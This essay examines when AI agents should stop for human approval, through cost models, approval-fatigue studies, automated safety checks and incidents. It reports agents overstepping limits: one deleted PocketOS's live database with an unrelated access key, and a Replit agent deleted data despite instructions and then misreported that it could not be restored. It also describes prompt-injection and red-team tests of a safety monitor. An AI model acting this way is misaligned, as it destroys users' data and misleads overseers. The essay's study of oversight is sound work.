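Suppose the agent instead moves the files to an archive that keeps them for 30 days. If the agent was wrong, staff can restore the files, and the mistake costs £1,000 in lost time. Prior approval now prevents an average loss of only 0.02 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £12. The reviewer's time and the blocked deletions cost £24.80, so prior approval costs more than it saves even if the reviewer answers instantly.

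But the £1,000 figure applies only if someone notices the mistake within 30 days. Suppose staff notice nine out of ten mistakes on their own, and each of the others costs the full £50,000. A reviewer could check the archive before the 30 days are over and catch 60% of the mistakes staff had missed. The table gives the average cost per deletion, including any missed storage savings.

| Policy | Permanent, £2 a minute | Permanent, £40 a minute | Archive, £2 a minute | Archive, £40 a minute |
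|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without review | £1,000 | £1,000 | £118 | £118 |
| Prior approval | £465 | £1,225 | £112 | £872 |
| Later review | – | – | £84 | £84 |
| Never delete | £196 | £196 | £196 | £196 |

Later review results in the smallest loss for the archive because nobody has to wait for it. The reviewer might also catch more than 60%, since there is time to open the actual files.

The rule compares prior approval only with acting unreviewed, so it overlooks the best choice for permanent deletion (the last row), which is to keep the files. A saving of £200 is too small to justify the risk, even with a reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes. At £2 a minute, prior approval becomes the cheapest policy only if a deletion saves more than about £490. The company should therefore ask whether the agent needs to take the action at all before working out who should approve it.

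### Where the ideas come from

Most of the rule comes from *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which gives a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires estimates of each one's chances of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm, how common failures are, and how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions are. In the rule above, d is one minus the reviewer's chance of a miss, and f is the reviewer's false alarm rate. Inagaki's takeoff model uses similar quantities.

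The delay term has a precedent in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013), a paper first presented in 1991. Horvitz and Rutledge built Protos, an experimental program for emergency medicine that calculated how likely a disease was. Protos stopped calculating when the benefit of a little more calculation was less than the harm from the delay.

In one example, Protos had to decide whether a patient had a severe breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy. It stopped after 20 seconds and advised against the treatment. When the researchers assumed delay was less harmful, it calculated for 40 seconds and could prove that this advice was best. Rutledge, an emergency physician, estimated the harms himself.

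Protos looked only one step ahead. A reviewer who did the same might stop because the next minute looked unproductive, even though they would have found the file that reveals the mistake within three minutes.

Horvitz and Rutledge described the harm from delay, D(t), either as a constant loss per second or as an exponential decline, in which an action loses a fixed share of its remaining value each second. If an action is worth £1,000 now and loses £20 a minute, a 20-minute delay costs £400. If it loses 2% of its remaining value each minute, the same delay costs about £330.

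The case for waiting before an irreversible act comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Dasgupta (2017) gives a short two-period version in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*. The following example of it uses invented numbers and ignores interest. Clearing a forest would earn £10 million this year. Next year people will learn whether the forest is valuable. There is a 40% chance that it is, in which case having cleared it would mean a loss of £50 million. Otherwise the cleared land will earn another £60 million.

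- Clearing now is worth 10 − 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = £26 million on average.
- Waiting a year, and clearing only if the forest turns out not to be valuable, is worth 0.6 × 60 = £36 million.

Clearing the forest now is better than never clearing it, but waiting a year is better still. The review rule also favours waiting. There is a 40% chance that clearing is wrong, which would mean a loss of £50 million, and a year's wait is certain to reveal the truth. Waiting therefore prevents an average loss of £20 million and costs £10 million in lost income. This result holds even without a dislike of risk, but it depends on the clearing being irreversible, since otherwise people could clear the forest now and restore it if necessary.

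OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also points out that waiting gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. In the review rule, d would then be zero. If a reviewer sees only the agent's own summary, d may be close to zero however long the agent waits. The chapter also notes that waiting can do irreversible harm, as when the climate warms while governments wait for better science.

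Few studies have measured how much this value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD cites one on forests in Costa Rica, where the value of waiting justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. A company would probably also do better to improve its estimates of p and L before refining the rest.

"Irreversible" is a vague word. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. It is more useful to estimate how much undoing an action would cost and how long it would remain possible, as with the archive's £1,000 and 30 days.

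### What share of an agent's actions to review

The rule deals with one action at a time. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask instead what share of an agent's actions a company should leave unreviewed. If that share is a, they give the average cost per action as

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here c_r is the cost of reviewing an action and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one. The factor β is how much worse the harm gets when other actions also go unreviewed, because mistakes spread. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent follows an instruction planted in a seller's web page and overpays by 20% on forty purchases before the monthly review.

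If mistakes don't spread, the company should review either everything or nothing. If they do, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The book works out three cases with β = 1.5.

| Harm compared with review cost | Share unreviewed, in the book | Share unreviewed, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 78% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 8% |
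| More than 1 | 0% | 0% |

The book's first figure fits a ratio of 0.3 rather than a third. The error hardly matters, because the cost changes little near the best share of unreviewed actions. With a review cost of £15 and harm of £5, the best share is 67%, which costs £11.67 per action. Leaving 78% unreviewed costs about 10p more, while reviewing nothing costs £12.50 and reviewing everything costs £15.

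The model's lack of a term for delay matters more. If every review also causes a delay, one can add the cost of the delay to c_r. In the case just described, a delay costing £5 per action is enough to make reviewing nothing the cheapest choice. If the harm is £20, reviewing everything is best under the original model, but with a delay costing £40 it is best to leave 58% of actions unreviewed.

The model also assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake and never blocks a correct action. Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated its parameters, so the percentages only illustrate how the trade-off works. They recommend a separate share for each type of action, and full review where the law requires a human decision.

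*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search for it in old records or ask one person, who is only sometimes available. The model assigns separate penalties to delay, searching, interrupting the person and the time the person takes to answer.

Under the model, an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra unit of work. Letting agents keep searching after they ask, and withdraw the question if they find the answer, can also lower the total cost even when it leads to more questions. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they interrupt people may therefore choose the wrong design.

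In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on this model cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask a person. But the model assumes that people always answer correctly, so it can't measure the value of a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Testing the rule

The company may not know the agent's error rate, p, but it can calculate the rate above which review is worth its cost. In the permanent-deletion example, this break-even rate is about 1 in 460 at £2 a minute and 1 in 36 at £40 a minute. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 36, the company would need to check about 110 deletions in a row without finding a mistake. For 1 in 460, it would need about 1,400, and it might have to start again with a new version of the agent.

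The reviewer's catch rate, d, is also uncertain, but at £2 a minute the review pays even if d is only 6.5%, while at £40 a minute d would have to be above 82%. Adding more reviews can lower the catch rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions will tend to approve a harmful one too, though its results come from modelling rather than experiments with people. Suppose a reviewer checks five risky deletions a day, each review prevents an average loss of £600, and adding 295 routine checks halves the catch rate. The company then loses an extra £1,500 a day on the risky deletions, so each routine check has to save more than £5 on average to make up for it.

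A reviewer and a machine may also miss the same mistakes. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the two as partly correlated sources of information, and finds that the best setting for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. Suppose that out of 100 wrong deletions, 60 are obvious and the reviewer catches 90% of them, while 40 are subtle and the reviewer catches 15%, which gives the 60% overall in the example. If the company adds an automatic check that removes 50 of the obvious ones, the reviewer will catch only 15 of the remaining 50, or 30%. The reviewer is no worse than before, but p and d have both halved, so the average loss prevented falls from £600 to £150. Using the machine's old error rate and the reviewer's old catch rate would therefore give the wrong answer.

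Catastrophic losses are harder to include in the calculation because nobody can estimate very small chances precisely. If a mistake would cost £10 billion and its chance is one in a million, a reviewer who catches 60% of such mistakes prevents an average loss of £6,000, and review will nearly always seem worthwhile. But if the true chance lies anywhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, the average loss prevented could be anywhere from £600 to £60,000.

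Averages are also a poor guide for a company that would not survive the first disaster. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day has about a 31% chance of causing at least one in a year. The reviewer reduces that to about 14%, which is still far too high. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than the average outcome. The company could set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster and remove the agent's ability to take any action that exceeds it.

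The rule can also strongly favour acting without review when doing nothing causes the harm. In the storage tank example, a computer is about to close the inflow valve. If an overflow costs £20,000 and closing the valve unnecessarily costs £5,000, with p, d and f as before, a reviewer would prevent an average loss of £60 by catching false alarms but cause an average loss of £980 by blocking correct decisions. Requiring prior approval would therefore be a bad choice even if the reviewer answered at once.

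The tank also shows why a cost per minute can be misleading. Waiting does no harm for the first 35 minutes after the alarm and then causes the whole loss. If answers take 20 minutes on average but one in ten takes more than 35, the expected loss from waiting is about £2,000. A calculation based only on the average answer time would put the expected loss at zero.

### If nobody answers

A system that asks for approval also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. It can cancel the action, hold it for longer or proceed. Proceeding costs p·L on average and cancelling costs (1 − p)·B, so proceeding is better than cancelling when

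p·L < (1 − p)·B

| Action | Average cost of proceeding | Average cost of cancelling | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion that saves £200 | £1,000 | £196 | Cancel |
| Move to the archive, with later review | £84 | £196 | Proceed |
| Closing the tank's valve | £100 | £19,600 | Proceed |
| Permanent deletion that saves £1,000 | £1,000 | £980 | Hold, then cancel |

In the last row, both defaults are expensive and an answer would help. With a review, the average cost before counting the delay would be £464, which is £516 less than cancelling. If an answer were sure to come in time, it would be worth holding the action for up to about four hours when delay costs £2 a minute, or 13 minutes when it costs £40. An answer usually isn't certain, and the longer nobody replies, the more likely it is that nobody is there. The hold should therefore have a time limit, probably well below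 these figures.

Designers of AI agents mostly favour cancelling an action when time runs out. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed security specification, denies deferred actions by default when they time out and forbids systems to proceed. *Right to History* (2026) also treats a timeout as a rejection. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) leaves the choice to each organisation's policy, which seems better as a general rule. A ban on proceeding suits purchases and deletions, which can usually wait until the next day, but it would let the tank overflow.

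Existing products often wait for an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that carry out an AI model's actions and ask people for permission. Four of the five harnesses tested on this point wait without a limit. Joshi explains that a timeout makes the decision for the person, while waiting forever can stall the work, and he suggests a single reminder as one way to reduce the problem. If it is already clear that nobody is watching, as in a scheduled overnight job, he would have the system refuse the action at once. That is sensible for actions where cancelling is the better default, because waiting would add delay when nobody is there to answer.

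An answer that arrives late may also be out of date. While the deletion waits, an employee might save new work in the old folder, and approving the original request would then destroy that work. In *Faramesh* (2026), after a person approves a request, the system evaluates it again under current conditions before acting. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) is stricter. If any fact behind a pending decision changes, the decision is no longer valid and the system has to decide again, even if the fact later changes back.

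## When should an AI agent stop and wait for approval?

A request for approval is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. Recent evidence suggests that people who approve a coding agent's commands one after another catch very few. But similar users often send back plans that an agent proposes. A mistaken deletion also does much less harm if the system keeps the data for two days. People may therefore supervise an agent better when it stops less often, provided that it stops at the right moments and someone has limited what it can do in between.

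### Where a person can step in

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "human in the loop", the usual phrase for human review, covers very different jobs. A person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a single transaction, watch the work, interrupt it, inspect the result or investigate an accident. Each job gives the person different information and delays the agent by a different amount. The table compares four common arrangements.

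| Arrangement | When the agent waits | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every command that no rule already allows | One command, often with little context |
| Approval of a plan | Once, before the work starts | The intended steps, but not what the agent will run into |
| Automatic approval within limits | Only when an action falls outside the limits | The exceptions |
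| Later review | Never | The finished work |

Most products combine several of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users restrict what the agent can access, and 14 let users write rules for it. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Users can click "always allow" to stop the prompts, but each click widens the agent's permissions, and nothing later narrows them.

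Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, tries to ask for approval only when it matters. The user first edits and accepts a plan. After that, a guard checks the label that the developer gave each type of action in advance (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Scrolling a page is labelled as never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead, while uploading a file is labelled as always irreversible, so the agent asks first. Clicking a button may be either, since one button might open a menu and another might pay for a flight, so a language model decides whether the click needs the user's approval.

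Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on how much damage an action could do, as well as whether it can be undone. An agent can't unsend a routine email, but the email may do no harm. If it takes a shop's website offline, someone can restart the site an hour later, but the shop will still have lost an hour's sales. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, therefore sort actions by both potential damage and reversibility. Their design blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person.

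Such rules could remove nearly all the prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates from a sample of nearly a million actions that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. The agent in the earlier example, which takes 600 actions an hour, would then ask for approval about five times an hour, and checking each hour's requests would take 5 minutes instead of 10 hours.

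But Claude itself classified those actions, often without seeing the wider system, and a guard can stop only the actions it recognises as irreversible. The agent also has to ask for approval before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request made after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

### How people supervise agents in practice

In the same study, Anthropic looked at how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

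That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so most users could wait and then check the result. One turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long.

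Claude Code also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Choosing an approach is usually a better use of a person's time than giving approval, because the agent may not know what the person wants.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but rejected 39% of plans. The gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. However, the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they have found a danger.

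Many users have stopped reading the commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of those rules allowed almost anything.

An agent that runs into an unexpected error may do something that was never in its plan. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

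### Approval fatigue

People who repeatedly answer the same kind of request tend to stop reading it, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code on a project set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of this difference may be because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

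Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and let through only six that people had rejected. Adding human approval would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers had no data of their own at stake, and someone guarding a company's live database might look harder. The testers did know they were being evaluated, though. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

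Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An AI model also graded the sessions.

The automatic check can also fail. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases, and the check still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it. Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded. The developer Simon Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, calls these "big claims". The test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of the same scenario usually turn out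 the same way, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Attackers will also keep looking for new methods.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. It returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

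Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than its user can follow, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill to judge it. If a developer then treats careless approvals as successes and trains the next model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

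The early steps have some support, including the studies of automation bias and lost skill described earlier. The last step is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test it. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, so its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced users who approve less and interrupt more may already be adapting.

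Their remedies are more persuasive than the general claim. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together. Organisations could give reviewers breaks, choose reviewers who don't benefit from the work being approved, and plant known errors among the requests. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted errors, the organisation has a rough estimate of the catch rate used in the review formula. Mitchell and colleagues warn that organisations could misuse these results to punish staff.

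### Amazon's criticism and the replies

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argued in June 2026 that human approval is not the gold standard many companies consider it. According to The Next Web, he compares reviewers to hospital nurses. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms may miss a real emergency. People who approve agents' actions start well, he says, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

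Amazon gives every agent its own identity and a maximum set of permissions, and uses fixed rules to block destructive actions. Whoever deploys an agent stays responsible for what it does. IBM has complained that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a person who had no real chance to catch a mistake takes the blame for it.

Holding people responsible afterward can make them more careful when they deploy an agent, but it doesn't restore lost data. The nurse example also supports a milder conclusion than Brandwine's, because a hospital with too many false alarms should fix its alarms and keep the nurse.

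Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident in which Amazon lost orders, linked to advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then required senior engineers to do additional reviews of changes made with AI. The requirement is compatible with Brandwine's criticism, because an expert who examines a whole change has a different job from a user who approves a hundred commands.

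Wang and colleagues give a more basic reason to keep people involved. Instructions such as "fix this bug" leave out what the user would and would not accept, and no model can recover information that nobody gave it. The same hidden instructions may also mislead both a model and the model that checks it. They add that none of their 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That point has weakened since Anthropic made an automatic check the default, but the missing information is still a good reason for an agent to ask.

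A person can also help without approving anything. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of scientists in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it as it happens and from steering it. Its title warns against relying only on a human in the loop. Because agents work fast and across several systems, a small mistake can spread before an audit finds it.

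### Nine seconds to delete a database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do a routine job in a test environment. The agent found that a login credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database. The volume was at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and the agent deleted it with an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

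Most of the timeline below comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane. The later entries come from Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) and Railway's release notes (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume with one command, in 9 seconds |
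| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive in public |
| Saturday 25 April | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental firms have no record of bookings made in the past three months |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
| Monday 27 April | Crane reports that Railway has recovered the data |
| Friday 1 May | Railway announces that deletions by this route can now be undone for 48 hours |

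PocketOS spent the weekend running on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway already gave people 48 hours to change their minds after they deleted a volume on its website. But *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, explains that the company's programming interface, which software uses, deleted volumes at once, even though programs act faster than people.

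Crane writes that every Railway access key had full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. PocketOS needed the key only to change web addresses. On either account, a key limited to that task would have prevented the deletion without human approval.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits a pattern that Amazon researchers found. Fortune (2026) reports that agents that reason for too long without checking the real system form increasingly inaccurate assumptions, then issue commands based on them.

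### Would a pause have helped?

A pause for approval would have done very little harm, because the job was routine and PocketOS's customers were not waiting for it. But a reviewer might have missed the mistake, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't show that it was live. Someone who shared the agent's assumption, or had already approved 50 commands that afternoon, might well have approved this one too. With a request worded "this volume holds your live database and its backups", the reviewer would have had a much better chance of noticing. Crane wants users to have to confirm by typing the volume's name or by another route, such as a text message.

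Review is never worthwhile for a harmless command, but even a poor reviewer can be worth having for an action as dangerous as permanent deletion. In the earlier deletion example, review at night was worthwhile even if the reviewer caught only 6.5% of the wrong deletions.

The 48-hour delay would have worked better than approval in this case because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request. Crane knew about the loss within 10 minutes, so even an hour's delay would have been enough. It probably helps if the data becomes unavailable immediately, because people then notice that the software has broken. For records that nobody opens until the end of the tax year, 48 hours may be too short.

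A similar case in July 2025 shows that telling an agent to wait for approval does not ensure that it will. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly reported that he could not restore it. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which prevents the dangerous action instead of requiring someone to approve it.

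Watching an agent helps only if the damage happens slowly enough for someone to intervene. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, someone who stopped it after 20 seconds would have saved about four fifths of them. At PocketOS, a single command did all the damage, so there was no chance to interrupt the agent partway through.

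These cases don't show how often agents delete live data, because news outlets don't report on agents that ask first or delete something nobody misses.

### What does waiting for people cost?

Companies let agents run without approval because they expect to get more done. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. If auto mode caused the whole difference, approval requests had been taking up about a fifth of users' time. But people who choose auto mode may have been more productive already, and counting pull requests doesn't measure how useful the changes are.

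Counting proposed changes can also hide mistakes. If a firm doubles its output and later reverses the same share of its changes, it reverses twice as many. A count of reversals also misses the many faults that developers fix with a further change.

Studies of how much AI speeds up programming have produced conflicting results. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment that found a large gain in speed on an isolated task, and another study in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on their own projects. A follow-up to the second study found signs of a gain, but changes in who took part made its size hard to measure. These studies measured the overall effect of AI tools, so they don't show how much time approval takes.

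Some programmers argue that writing code was never the main bottleneck, because understanding, debugging and changing it take so much time. Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast, but the whole process from idea to release only 1.25 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the steps that did not speed up must have taken 70% of the original time. Human approval therefore took at most 70%, and probably much less, because those steps may also include testing, deciding what to build and waiting for customers.

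Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Improvements in the agent could explain both changes. The remaining interventions may still have been worthwhile, since steering an agent towards the right solution can save more time than it takes.

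None of these figures measures the delay. A company could measure it by recording when an agent asks for approval, when a person answers, and whether the agent had other work in the meantime. It could then give randomly chosen teams fewer approval steps and compare them with the rest on how much finished software they release and how many faults their customers find.

### Choosing when to pause

Reichel and colleagues propose "deliberate pacing", in which teams decide when an agent should run and when it should wait. They distinguish speed, the amount of software produced in a given time, from pace, how that speed is spread over time. An agent might work without interruption for an hour, then stop before a decision that much of the later work will depend on.

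In their example, an agent chooses an outside component and builds several parts of a program around it. By the time a developer sees the result, changing the choice means redoing much of the work. Suppose the choice is wrong one time in ten, and correcting it takes 15 minutes at the start but 5 hours at the end. If the developer spots every wrong choice, a 10-minute review at the start saves an average of 28.5 minutes of correction time.

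But an early review may come before there is enough to judge. If the developer can recognise only a third of the wrong choices at that stage, the review saves 9.5 minutes, slightly less than it takes. Agents also make some rework faster. If an agent could redo everything in 30 minutes, even a perfect early review would save only 1.5 minutes on average, so it would be better to wait for the result.

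Reichel and colleagues have not tried this with real teams. They base the proposal on 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them non-academic. Most of these assume that developers write the code themselves and think about it as they write. An agent can finish the code before anyone has thought about it. The researchers plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and later review, and to measure rework as well as time. Until someone makes this comparison, the case for pausing before choices that are hard to reverse rests on reasoning like the example above.

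### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An agent that only writes code would usually fall outside this requirement. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or reverse that output, and intervene. The article also calls for a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

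Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that fits the system's risk, setting and degree of autonomy. Monitoring or a delayed action could be enough, and a person doesn't generally have to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

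As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date its rules for most high-risk uses would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the current text before relying on these dates.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules include little about whether people can realistically follow them. Regulators could use the word "effectively" to make a company that relies on an approval button show what share of planted errors its reviewers catch, and a rate near 13.6% would be hard to defend.
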